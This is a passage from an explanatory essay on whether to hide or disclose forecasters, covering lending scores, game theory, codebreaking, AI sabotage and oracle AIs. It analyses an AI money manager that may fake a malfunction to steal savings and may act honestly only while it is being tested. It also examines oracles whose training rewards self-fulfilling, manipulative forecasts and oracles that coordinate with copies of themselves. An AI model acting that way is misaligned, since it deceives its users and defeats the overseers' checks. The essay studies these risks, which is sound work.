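People taking part in Newcomb's problem can't affect the prediction because it has already been made, whereas loan applicants can still change the information a bank's forecaster uses. Banks often keep their scoring rules secret so that applicants can't exploit them, but applicants can try to infer the rules from who gets a loan.

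In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied how this guessing affects the bank. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with credit scores of at least 600 will repay. Anyone can add up to 50 points by tricks such as opening extra credit cards, which don't make them any more likely to repay. If the rule is public, the bank should require 650, because everyone who started with at least 600 can reach that score and nobody else can.

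Suppose the bank keeps the 650 requirement secret, and applicants believe it is 640. Those who start between 600 and 639 raise their scores to 640 and stop. Those who start between 640 and 649 think they already qualify and do nothing. The bank rejects all of them, including every reliable borrower, because they misjudged the requirement by 10 points.

If applicants believe the requirement is 660, the bank wrongly rejects only those between 600 and 609, who don't try to raise their scores because they think they can't reach 660. Others get their loans but may put more effort into raising their scores than necessary.

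Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule. Suppose the bank would misjudge 5% of applicants under a public rule, and secrecy changes its decision for 12% of all applicants. At most 5% can go from wrong to right, so at least 7% must go from right to wrong, which raises the error rate by at least two percentage points. In general, secrecy makes the bank less accurate whenever it changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the public rule misjudges. Otherwise it can make the bank more accurate, so the price can be negative.

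The researchers then simulated applicants using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lending platform. When each applicant could learn from only a few other cases, secrecy reduced the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The loss was still about 4 points when each could learn from 4,096 cases. When applicants had very little information, the bank rejected roughly half of those who deserved approval and would have received it under a public rule.

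Applicants with few contacts did worse because they had fewer results to learn from. Those results could also be misleading. One simulated applicant would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all of her contacts had been denied loans, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was rejected.

These figures describe how applicants would behave if they followed the researchers' learning method, not how Prosper's customers actually behaved. The researchers also used the platform's own risk score to decide which applicants were deserving, rather than whether they repaid. The simulated bank set its rule as if applicants knew it. A bank that could anticipate applicants' mistaken guesses about the rule could allow for them, though secrecy makes those guesses harder to anticipate.

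Real applicants try to work out hidden rules. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that aimed to reconstruct the company SCHUFA's secret credit score. Americans can find plenty of online advice about improving their credit scores. These examples show why secrecy may not prevent gaming, but not how accurately people infer the rules or whether lenders make worse decisions as a result.

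Applicants and institutions may also keep adapting to each other as new decisions provide more clues. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines whether to disclose a classifier or keep it secret when these interactions repeat.

The same choice arises for a tax office that uses a secret score to select returns for audit. Taxpayers might infer part of the rule from who gets audited, and honest people who guess wrongly might avoid legitimate deductions for fear of an audit. Researchers could measure these effects by comparing random audits from before and after the office disclosed part of its rule. The audits would need to be random because the office's usual audits cover only the taxpayers selected by its score, so they wouldn't show whether evasion had changed among all taxpayers.

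## Should the owner hide the forecaster or make it known?

Banks and tax offices often hide their scoring rules, but people know they are being scored. A forecaster's owner could also hide its existence, or announce the forecaster and promise not to use it. The best choice depends largely on how other people behave once they know the forecaster exists.

### When more knowledge leaves its owner worse off

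Someone who faces no opponent never loses by knowing more. Suppose a farmer can plant wheat, which is worth 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, or millet, which is worth 60 either way. With a 30% chance of drought, wheat earns 70 on average, so without a forecast the farmer always plants it. With an infallible forecast, the farmer would switch to millet before a drought and average 88 (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60). A useless forecast would do no harm, because the farmer could ignore it.

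The statistician David Blackwell turned this idea into a theorem in the early 1950s. As Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) explain in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, one source of information is at least as good as another for every lone decision maker, whatever the stakes, exactly when adding noise to the first source can imitate the second.

Opponents change this, because they can respond to what a player knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two manufacturers deciding how much to produce. To use invented numbers, suppose North Mill and South Mill produce flour at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If they decide at the same time, each produces 40, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600.

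Suppose South Mill has a perfect forecaster and North Mill knows it. North Mill raises its output to 60, because South Mill will foresee this and cut its own to 30. The price falls to 30, so North Mill earns 1,800 and South Mill earns 900. If North Mill had not known about the forecaster, it would have produced 40 as before, and South Mill would still have earned 1,600. South Mill therefore gains nothing from the forecaster while it is secret, and loses 700 once North Mill knows about it.

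South Mill is in the same position as the all-knowing driver in Chicken, who has to swerve. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that in almost any game, some small change to the set-up would give a player less information and a higher expected payoff, unless there are limits on which changes are possible.

Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show with examples that information can benefit every player, only the one who receives it, only the others, or nobody. But in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, extra knowledge can't hurt the player who receives it, provided that the players share the same beliefs. That player already had a strategy that guaranteed a certain average result whatever the opponent did, and can still use it after learning more, so the guaranteed result can't fall.

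The owner of a forecaster may not be a player in the game. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) studied a "maven" who knows something relevant to a game that other people are playing. They worked out which outcomes the maven could bring about by choosing what to tell the players. A government that owns a drought forecaster but buys no grain would be such a maven, and could influence the market by briefing only some merchants.

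### More knowledge or more awareness?

Another invented example separates the effect of having a forecaster from the effect of others knowing about it. Rosa and Tom each stock their shops with umbrellas or sunhats for a summer that is equally likely to be wet or dry. Rosa orders first, and Tom sees her order. If they order the same goods, they share the trade and earn 2 each whatever the weather. If they order different goods, the one whose goods suit the weather earns 6 and the other earns nothing.

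When neither has a forecaster, Tom does best to order the opposite of what Rosa ordered, and each earns 3 on average. If Rosa has a perfect forecaster and Tom knows it, he copies her order, and each earns 2. If Tom doesn't know about the forecaster, he still orders the opposite, so Rosa earns 6 and he earns nothing.

Rosa's payoff was 1 lower when she knew the weather and Tom was aware of it than when she didn't know the weather, but her knowledge alone doesn't explain the difference, because Tom also knew something new about Rosa. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to comparing the equilibria of two different games in this way. He argues that both situations should be part of one larger game in which the players have incomplete information.

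In the shop example, Tom believes with probability q that Rosa has a forecaster. Her order is then right with probability q + (1 − q)/2, so ordering the opposite earns him 3(1 − q) on average, compared with 2 for copying her. If q is below one-third, he orders the opposite, and Rosa earns 6 with a forecaster and 3 without one. If q is above one-third, he copies her, and she earns 2 with or without one.

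As long as Tom's belief stays the same, then, the forecaster never makes Rosa worse off. Neyman proved more generally that if only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium. The other players can't tell whether it has improved, so they behave the same either way, and the player can always ignore the new information.

The theorem shows that an owner can safely acquire a forecaster if doing so leaves everyone else's beliefs unchanged. An announcement can change those beliefs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that announcing the forecaster is safe. For example, if an announcement raised q from 10% to 100%, Rosa's earnings would fall from 6 to 2.

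Rosa would also earn only 2 if Tom wrongly believed that she had a forecaster. A government that can't convince its rivals that it has no forecaster may build one, since it already suffers from their suspicion.

### An AI manager that might cheat

A forecaster can also be valuable mainly because others know about it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice, who is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. An honest AI would make a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble would split. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000.

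Alice would trust a manager that cheated less than 20% of the time, because she gains $25,000 if it is honest and loses $100,000 if it cheats. But if Bobble were sure that she would trust it, it would always cheat. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, Alice therefore keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in an isolated test, which shows whether it will cheat. If she pays for the test, she hires the manager only if it turns out to be honest. Two conditions must hold in the cooperative equilibrium.

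The first concerns Alice. Let d be the probability that the manager cheats. In thousands of dollars, checking earns her 25(1 − d) − 7 on average, and trusting blindly earns 25(1 − d) − 100d. If one option earned more, she would always choose that option, and Bobble would take advantage of it. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so the manager cheats 7% of the time.

Bobble must also be indifferent between honesty and cheating. Honesty earns it $25,000, while cheating earns $150,000 if Alice doesn't check and nothing if she does. The two earn the same on average when Alice checks with probability 5/6. On average, Alice then gains $25,000 × 0.93 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble gains $25,000.

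If the price of a check fell to $2,000, Alice would still check five times out of six, because that rate depends only on what Bobble can gain by cheating. The manager would cheat less often, only 2% of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $22,500.

Alice gains only because Bobble knows that she can check. If Bobble didn't know, it would expect her to stay away and would have no reason to make the manager honest, so she would pay $7,000 only to learn that the manager would cheat. She should therefore make the forecaster known. But she should keep secret whether she has used it on a particular occasion, since a manager that knew she had skipped the check would cheat.

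Alice would do even better if she could commit to checking slightly more than five times out of six. Bobble would then always prefer to be honest, and Alice would gain about $19,200 on average. Without that commitment, she would be tempted to skip the check and save the fee once she expected Bobble to be honest.

Making the forecaster known also doesn't guarantee cooperation. If Alice expects the manager to cheat at least 72% of the time, she will find an honest manager too rarely to recover the $7,000 cost of each check. She will walk away without checking, and Bobble will have no reason to improve.

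Kovařík and colleagues assume that the check is never wrong. Suppose instead that it clears a cheating manager 10% of the time but never accuses an honest one. By the same calculations, Alice has to check about 93% of the time, the manager cheats 7.8% of the time, and she gains about $15,300. If the check cleared a cheating manager more than one time in six, the manager would do better by cheating even if Alice checked every time. As with the factory and the regulator, how accurate the check must be depends on how tempting it is to cheat.

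The paper also acknowledges practical difficulties. The company could hand over fake code or change the code afterward, and a capable AI might notice that it was being tested and behave honestly only during the test.

### When foresight helps one side or neither

The paper proves that foresight makes a better outcome possible for both players in generalized trust games if it takes few enough resources. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the predicted player could commit to a move in advance. The results differ in other games.

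One game is like matching pennies, but with whole numbers. The predictor wins 1 if it matches the other player's number and loses 1 otherwise. With ten numbers to choose from, an ordinary player in the predictor's position would lose 0.8 on average, while a perfect predictor would win 1 every time.

In another, a man proposes a joint business that would earn him and his partner 100 each. The partner keeps her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Guessing the password correctly would raise his payoff to 200 and reduce hers to −10, but a wrong guess would send him to jail, which he values at −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try. If he had a forecaster that could predict her choice, he would steal the money. She would expect this and refuse to go into business with him.

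The table compares average payoffs, with the forecaster's owner first. The payoffs are based on the invented numbers for the flour mills and, apart from the $7,000 check, include no cost for foresight.

| Game | Nobody has a forecaster | Everyone knows of the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI manager (thousands of dollars) | 0, 0 | 16.25, 25 |
| Matching a number from 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 |
| Flour mills | 1,600, 1,600 | 900, 1,800 |
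| Business with a password | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |

The man with the forecaster would rather not have it, or would like to prove that he won't use it. He doesn't need to remove all doubt, because the partner gains 100 if he is honest and loses only 10 if he isn't. She would accept unless she was more than about 91% sure that he could predict her password. If she would lose 400 from a theft instead of 10, she would refuse once that probability exceeded 20%.

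The owner can't always avoid harm by leaving the forecaster unused. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which foresight creates an additional equilibrium where its owner earns 1 instead of 2, even though using it is free and voluntary. They also describe a game in which both sides can profit only if foresight is neither free nor too expensive. The other side would exploit an owner who never looked, while an owner who always looked would exploit the other side.

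Most of these results concern idealized games, but there is some evidence that people understand the value of not knowing. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, told pairs of participants that they would play one of two games. Each participant could find out for free which game it was, and their partner learned before play began whether they had chosen to. Participants recognized that declining the information could make their partner more cooperative, and their choices to decline were consistent with rational play.

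In the laboratory, partners could trust the researchers' report of whether someone had looked, but a company or government that claims to have ignored its forecaster usually can't offer proof as convincing.

### If the manager can toss a coin

The 2023 calculations assume that Alice's check reveals exactly what the manager will do, even if the manager chooses at random. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues consider a check that reveals only the odds of each action.

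In their version, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either earn each of them $20,000 or steal the loan. A check on the robot costs $2,000. If the check revealed the robot's exact action, the earlier calculation would apply, so the robot would cheat 2% of the time and Alice would gain $17,600 on average.

Now suppose Bob submits a robot that chooses at random but is honest 99% of the time. Alice learns the odds and still lends, because the loan is worthwhile on average. Bob can lower the robot's honesty to 100/120, or 83.3%, before she would rather keep her money. The $2,000 for the check doesn't affect that decision, because she has already paid it. But a loan to a robot that is honest 83.3% of the time earns her nothing on average, so she can't recover the fee and has no reason to check. Bob therefore gets no loan, as at the start.

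The check can become useful again if Alice can trust the robot only partly. Suppose she can protect some of the money, so that honesty earns each side $10,000 and a theft moves $25,000 from her to Bob. If p is the probability of honesty, full trust earns her 120p − 100 on average and partial trust earns her 35p − 25, in thousands of dollars. Full trust is better only if p is above 75/85, or 88.2%. Bob has a reason to keep the robot at least this honest, because he earns more when she trusts it fully.

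In the equilibrium for these payoffs, Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot, but 8% of the time he replaces it with one that always cheats. Alice checks about 31% of the time and otherwise offers partial trust without checking. She gains about $3,400 on average and he gains about $17,200.

A forecaster that reveals only odds is also safer for others with something to hide. In the password example, it would reveal that the partner picks four letters at random but not which letters, so she could still go into business. An owner who wants to be trusted might therefore choose a forecaster that predicts general tendencies but not individual secrets.

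### Using secret knowledge without exposing it

Governments have faced a similar problem after breaking an enemy's code. They can read the enemy's plans only until the enemy suspects that the code is broken, so each time they act on the information, they risk losing access to it.

An example with two mountain passes shows how large this loss can be. Only one pass is open this winter. It is equally likely to be the northern or the southern one, and only the raiders' forecaster knows which. Each day the raiders try one pass and the defender guards one. A raid succeeds if the pass they try is open and unguarded. The defender learns only which pass the raiders tried.

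On a single day, raiders who know the open pass succeed half the time. Without a forecaster they succeed a quarter of the time, because they also have to guess which pass is open. But if informed raiders always use the open pass, the defender learns which one it is after the first raid and guards it for the rest of the winter.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found the most that an informed player can earn per round when a zero-sum game like this lasts a very long time. Lehrer and Rosenberg restate their result. First, let p be the probability that the northern pass is open, and find what the raiders would earn if neither side knew more than that. Here it is

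u(p) = p(1 − p).

The informed player's long-run average is the height of the lowest concave curve on or above u, where a concave curve is one that never bends upward. Since p(1 − p) is concave, the long-run average is u(1/2) = 0.25, which is what the raiders would earn without a forecaster. They can double their chance of success on one decisive day, but can't keep that advantage for the whole winter. In games where u is not concave, the informed player can gain by revealing some or all of the secret.

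During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. The resulting intelligence, known as Ultra, often included the routes of ships supplying German and Italian forces in North Africa. Before attacking such ships, the British often sent an aircraft to fly within sight of them, so that the crews would attribute the attack to aerial reconnaissance. The enemy could see that the British had located the ships, but had an ordinary explanation for how. This precaution required extra flights and could delay an attack.

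American forces used a similar cover in April 1943, after learning the itinerary of the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto from decoded messages. They shot down his plane and spread a story that observers on the islands had spotted him.

Even unconfirmed suspicion can hurt the owner. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, repeatedly worried that the Allies were reading his messages, although investigations reassured him that Enigma was secure. In February 1942, his submarines in the Atlantic began using an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and the British couldn't read most of their messages until December.

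Open disclosure could end access. In 1927, the British government quoted decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. Soviet diplomats soon adopted a cipher that Britain couldn't break. Ten years earlier, Britain had been more careful with the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. It obtained a second copy in Mexico City so it could show the Americans the message without revealing that it was reading diplomatic cables. An operator could likewise publish a forecast and attribute it to ordinary analysis.

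Historians generally reject the popular story that Winston Churchill let German bombers destroy much of Coventry in November 1940 to keep Ultra secret, because the decoded messages had not clearly identified the target in time.

These historical cases are good evidence that secret knowledge loses value when an enemy can easily change the source. They may overstate the danger for an AI forecaster. Germany could replace its cipher machines, but a country can't easily hide its harvest from a system that relies on public evidence.

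### Revealing a capability to influence a rival

A capability can't deter a rival that has never heard of it. A state can gain political influence by revealing a secret military capability, but doing so also gives the rival a chance to develop countermeasures. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied the choice between hiding and revealing such capabilities in American competition with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They argue that it depends on how well the rival could respond and on whether the state has other capabilities that could do the same job.

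Green and Long's argument suggests concealing a forecaster that depends on one vulnerable source, such as an unencrypted radio link. A state could more safely reveal one that combines thousands of sources, because a rival would have to disguise all of them. This extension to forecasting is plausible, but their evidence is about military capabilities whose effects a rival could understand. A rival may find it much harder to judge what an AI forecaster can do.

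That uncertainty could be dangerous. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation explored it in workshops with experts for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Nuclear deterrence requires each side to believe that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back. An AI system that could predict the location of mobile missiles or submarines would weaken that belief. Geist and Lohn point out that the system might be destabilizing even if it didn't work, as long as the rival thought it did.

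A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability q that its rival has a forecaster able to find its hidden missiles. If the rival has one, there is a 50% chance that it will attack, which would do the government 100 units of harm. Striking first would do the government 30 units of harm whether or not the rival has a forecaster. Waiting does 50q units of harm on average, so the government strikes first if q is above 60%.

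If it could instead sabotage the forecaster at a cost of 5, it would do so once q exceeded 10%. A government is therefore likely to consider sabotage long before it considers war, provided sabotage works and doesn't itself start a war. Both responses are existence effects, so even a false rumor of a forecaster could cause them.

### Sabotage and racing

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a policy argument on this kind of fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and possibly later with attacks on data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking such a lead.

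The argument requires rivals to know roughly how far a project has advanced. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, questioned whether they can in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government that couldn't observe a project's progress might sabotage it too late, or attack a harmless one by mistake. Concealment can prevent an attack if rivals never suspect the project, but if they do suspect it, secrecy may lead them to assume the worst.

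We can only guess whether states would behave this way toward an AI forecaster. The closest historical evidence is about weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, before it began operating, but Iraq responded by expanding a secret weapons program. An attack on a visible project can therefore lead its owner to do later work in secret.

Iraq's experience two decades later shows the danger of leaving a capability in doubt. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded, claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it had no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein later told an American interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react to his obstruction of inspectors. The uncertainty that he hoped would deter Iran made it easier for the United States to justify an invasion, though other motives also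 contributed to the war.

A rival may also respond by building its own system. The United States developed an atomic bomb in the 1940s partly because it feared Germany would build one, but Germany never came close. A secret forecaster, or a rumor of one, could start a similar race.

Telling competitors where they stand might not slow them down. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams competing to build a powerful AI, each of which could move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger increased when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is only slightly behind, for example, may cut precautions to catch up. The model is simplified, and its teams can't negotiate or inspect one another, whereas governments could.

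### Conceal, announce or promise restraint

Concealment makes the most sense when the owner wants to exploit a rival's ordinary behavior and the rival could easily change that behavior. Codebreakers were in this position. So is a market insider, who profits more when dealers doubt that there is an insider. The owner also needs innocent explanations for its actions, such as a reconnaissance flight. Secrecy works better for a few important decisions than for daily use, because frequent use gives a rival many chances to notice a pattern. The models and the history of codebreaking both support this advice.

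An owner that is unsure whether to disclose its forecaster has a reason to start with secrecy, because it can announce the forecaster later but can't make people forget an announcement. But if the secret is likely to get out, explaining the forecaster early might cause less alarm than a leak that leaves rivals guessing about the forecaster's purpose.

If the owner mainly wants others to behave honestly, it should usually disclose that the forecaster exists, as Alice does. She has to show that the forecaster works, because anyone worried about being cheated has a reason to claim they can detect cheating. She could catch a few cheats in public tests, without revealing when she will check next. This advice is based on the trust-game models, and it is less well supported if the other side can randomize or recognize a test.

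A promise not to use the forecaster is most valuable when potential partners fear exploitation. South Mill would earn 1,600 instead of 900 if it could convince North Mill that it would produce 40 whatever it foresaw. But suppose North Mill doubted the promise and produced 60. South Mill would then earn 800 by producing 40 as promised and 900 by cutting its output to 30. It would need a reason worth more than 100 to keep the promise, such as a contractual penalty for breaking it.

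A promise can also reduce fear without removing it. In the missile example, suppose a credible promise cut the chance of an attack from 50% to 25%. The expected loss from waiting would then be at most 25, compared with 30 from a first strike, so the other government would never strike first. But it would still sabotage the forecaster if it thought the forecaster was more than 20% likely to exist.

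Owners can make such promises more believable by giving up the ability to break them. The man in the password example could let his partner choose her password on a device that his forecaster can't observe. A government could let inspectors verify that its forecaster receives no data about a rival's missiles, though the inspectors might be unable to rule out a second, hidden system. They would need access to the government's data and computers, and that access could reveal how the forecaster works and make it easier to sabotage.

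## Does keeping an oracle AI's answers secret stop them from shaping events?

An operator with no rivals may still want secrecy, because training an oracle AI for accuracy can also reward self-fulfilling answers. The best-known proposal for preventing this is to hide some of the answers and train the oracle only on those.

### Why accuracy can reward influence

Performative prediction occurs when a forecast influences what it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data that follows after a predictive model is put into use. On this definition, people respond to the model as a whole, so the answers it usually gives can matter as well as the one it gives today.

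Developers can grade probability forecasts with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives a forecaster its best average score for reporting what it believes. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that do affect the outcome.

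In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast, p, of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI announces a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, the actual chance matches the forecast, so the last term is zero. But none of these forecasts has the lowest average squared error, which is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p². The error is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90% and 0.24 for 60%. Announcing that a run is certain would raise its chance to 94.6% and give an average error of only 0.054. Training purely for accuracy therefore favors an exaggerated forecast that brings down a bank which would probably have survived a forecast of 10%.

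Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule, one that gives the top score only to the true belief, fails in some situations of this kind. It can fail even when only one forecast would come true. With two outcomes, such as a run or no run, developers can choose a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But that rule must penalize mistakes near some probabilities far more heavily than mistakes near others, so an AI trained on it may forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no rule can entirely remove the error, which grows with the forecast's influence.

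*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise found that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation. In Chan's model, which adds audits of the forecaster, a simple class of scoring rules avoids the problem, but only for questions with two possible outcomes.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to leave the scoring rule alone and change which answers it applies to. Their design, the counterfactual oracle, works in five steps:

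1. The operator asks a question that a computer can check later, such as how much profit a company will make next quarter.
2. The oracle writes its answer.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, perhaps once in every 100 questions.
4. If the answer survives, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.

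Let o be the answer, F the company's profit and S(F, o) the score. The average reward for answering o is

P(erased) × E[S(F, o) | erased].

In an erased episode, nobody has read o, so F doesn't depend on it. The best answer is therefore E[F | erased], the expected profit if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle gains nothing by alarming or flattering readers, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing in a diagram where no path leads from the world where people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

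Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the device erased a forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When investors and customers read the forecast, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast profits in the erased cases almost perfectly, but its published forecasts stayed wrong, as the design implies. For example, a company that would make 6 if nobody read the forecast made 7.8 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6) after the network published a forecast of 6.

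A published forecast for this company would have to be 10.5 to come true, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions for this reason. Anyone who reads the answer knows it rests on the false assumption that nobody would read it.

The design also needs a lot of questions for training. If the device erases 1% of answers, an operator who asks 10,000 questions loses 100 answers and gets only 100 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. The operator would then lose no answers, but the forecasts could presumably be only as good as the system's model of a world that nobody observes.

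### When people act on the answer they expect

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument requires only that a hidden answer can't affect the outcome, so it still works if people know about the oracle and respond to its existence. But in their experiment, profits in episodes where the answer was erased were always 26 − i, as if investors without a forecast behaved as they would in a world without an oracle.

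Suppose instead that investors have read many of the oracle's forecasts and know that it usually predicts 6 for this company. One quarter the device erases the forecast, so investors act on the 6 they expected. The company still makes 7.8, and training raises the oracle's next forecast to 7.8. Once investors expect 7.8, the profit in erased episodes rises to 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and training raises the forecast again. This continues until the forecast reaches 10.5.

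Although nobody read the answers used in training, the oracle makes the same forecast as one trained to be correct when its answers are public. It no longer predicts the profit of 6 that would occur without an oracle.

Let h be the oracle's habit, the answer it usually gives to questions like this one. The profit in an erased episode is 4.2 + 0.6h, whatever the hidden answer o is. Erasure therefore removes the influence of one answer but not that of the oracle's known habits. The investors' reaction is an existence effect of the hidden answer, but they learned the habit from the content of earlier answers. The oracle's past published answers thus affect the results that train it now.

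Outsiders can form expectations about the oracle's answers even if the operator has never published anything, because they may share much of the oracle's evidence or have access to a similar public model. If they expect a forecast of 8 for the company and act on it, the profit in erased episodes is 9, whether or not the oracle would answer 8. Training can't lead the oracle back to 6 until outsiders stop acting on the forecast they imagine.

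A missing answer can also cause a reaction. If the oracle publishes a forecast every quarter, investors will notice a gap and may take it as bad news unless they know the forecast was erased at random. The oracle would then learn how people behave when a forecast unexpectedly disappears, which may differ from how they behave when they have never had one.

### When training could reward a habit

Judging from the sources' models, whether training on erased answers rewards an oracle for its habits depends on whether developers adjust the oracle one answer at a time or compare its long-run results. The sources don't test this.

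Suppose the newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on each of a series of banks that are all alike. When a forecast is missing, readers assume the usual one, h, so the chance of a run is f(h). Developers adjust the AI's usual forecast to match how often runs happen in erased episodes, then wait for readers to notice the change before adjusting it again. If the AI starts at 50%, its forecast falls to 48%, 45%, 41% and eventually 10%. If it starts at 70%, its forecast rises to 72%, 74%, 76% and eventually 90%. The AI's starting forecast therefore determines whether most of the town's banks end up having runs.

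Training in this case doesn't reward the AI for influencing anyone. It changes only the forecasts that turn out wrong, so it leaves alone those that come true because people expected the AI to make them.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores this kind of selection. Its characters argue about whether a prediction machine will start to manipulate people although nobody designed it to. Training changes a self-defeating prediction because it produces an error, but a self-fulfilling one produces no error and survives. This weakens one reassuring argument in the story, that training doesn't look ahead and only nudges the machine toward predictions that would have been more accurate. The story is about predictions that people read, but the same selection also applies to predictions that people have merely come to expect.

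This kind of training seems safer to Oesterheld and colleagues than building an AI that picks the forecast with the best score. If each adjustment treats people's reaction as fixed, training can settle on a forecast that comes true, and accidents such as the starting point determine which one. In the bank example, however, an accident can still leave the town with a 90% chance of a run.

Suppose the developers run several versions of the AI for a year each and keep the one with the lowest average error in erased episodes. Readers have time to learn each version's habits. A version known to forecast a 10% chance of a run has an average error of 0.09. A version known to forecast that a run is certain has an average error of only 0.054, because readers who find its forecast missing assume the worst and withdraw their money. The developers would therefore keep the second version. Erasure removes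 the reward for giving a single alarming answer, but choosing between versions this way restores the same reward for giving alarming answers habitually.

Adjusting one answer at a time would work against that habit. While readers are sure a run will happen, its true chance is 94.6%. A hidden forecast of 94.6% then has an average error of 0.051, slightly lower than the 0.054 for a forecast of 100%. Training would therefore pull the forecast down, but only to 90%.

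An oracle's habits can be rewarded in this way only if outsiders learn them, the same version stays in use long enough for outsiders' reactions to affect its scores, and the developers credit it with results from many episodes. Replacing the oracle often or asking it about things people can't influence, such as next month's rainfall, would weaken the effect.

An oracle's influence on events also depends on whether it is myopic, which Rubi and Johannes define as treating each prediction in isolation. A non-myopic oracle might accept a worse score now to influence which questions people ask later. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce myopia by default, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it.

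Even a myopic oracle could favor a habit of giving alarming answers if it reasoned like someone who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. It would treat its answer as evidence of how it usually answers, and so of what readers expect. Answering "a run is certain" would then be evidence that readers are already withdrawing their money, so the oracle would judge that answer the most accurate even when nobody will read it. Rubi and Johannes warn more generally that such an oracle could coordinate with past and future copies of itself.

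### When there is more than one oracle

People who can't read one oracle's answer may consult another. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its own answer, but people will still read the other's. If each company independently erases 1% of its oracle's answers, the other company's answer is public in 99% of the episodes used to train either oracle.

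Each oracle therefore learns to predict a world in which people have read the other's answers, and its own published answers change what the other has to predict. The two can stop changing only when they reach a forecast that comes true once people have read it. They can reach such a forecast together even though secrecy was meant to stop training from favoring one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke saw a version of this problem and warned operators never to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. An operator can follow that rule but can't impose it on competitors. The companies could use a shared random draw to erase their answers to the same questions at the same time, but they would have to agree on which questions are the same, and the draw wouldn't change either oracle's habits.

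An oracle can fall into this pattern without modeling itself. Suppose it has no information about its own existence but has learned that another machine's forecasts nearly always come true. It will then favor predicted futures in which that machine makes a correct forecast, including those in which the forecast is correct only because people believed it.

### Reporting a range of answers

Heitzig accepts that answers will influence people, and tries to stop the oracle from choosing among the answers that would come true. In the startup example, the founder has a 40% chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, but forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if the oracle gave them. An oracle that has to give one number could learn to pick whichever suits some hidden goal.

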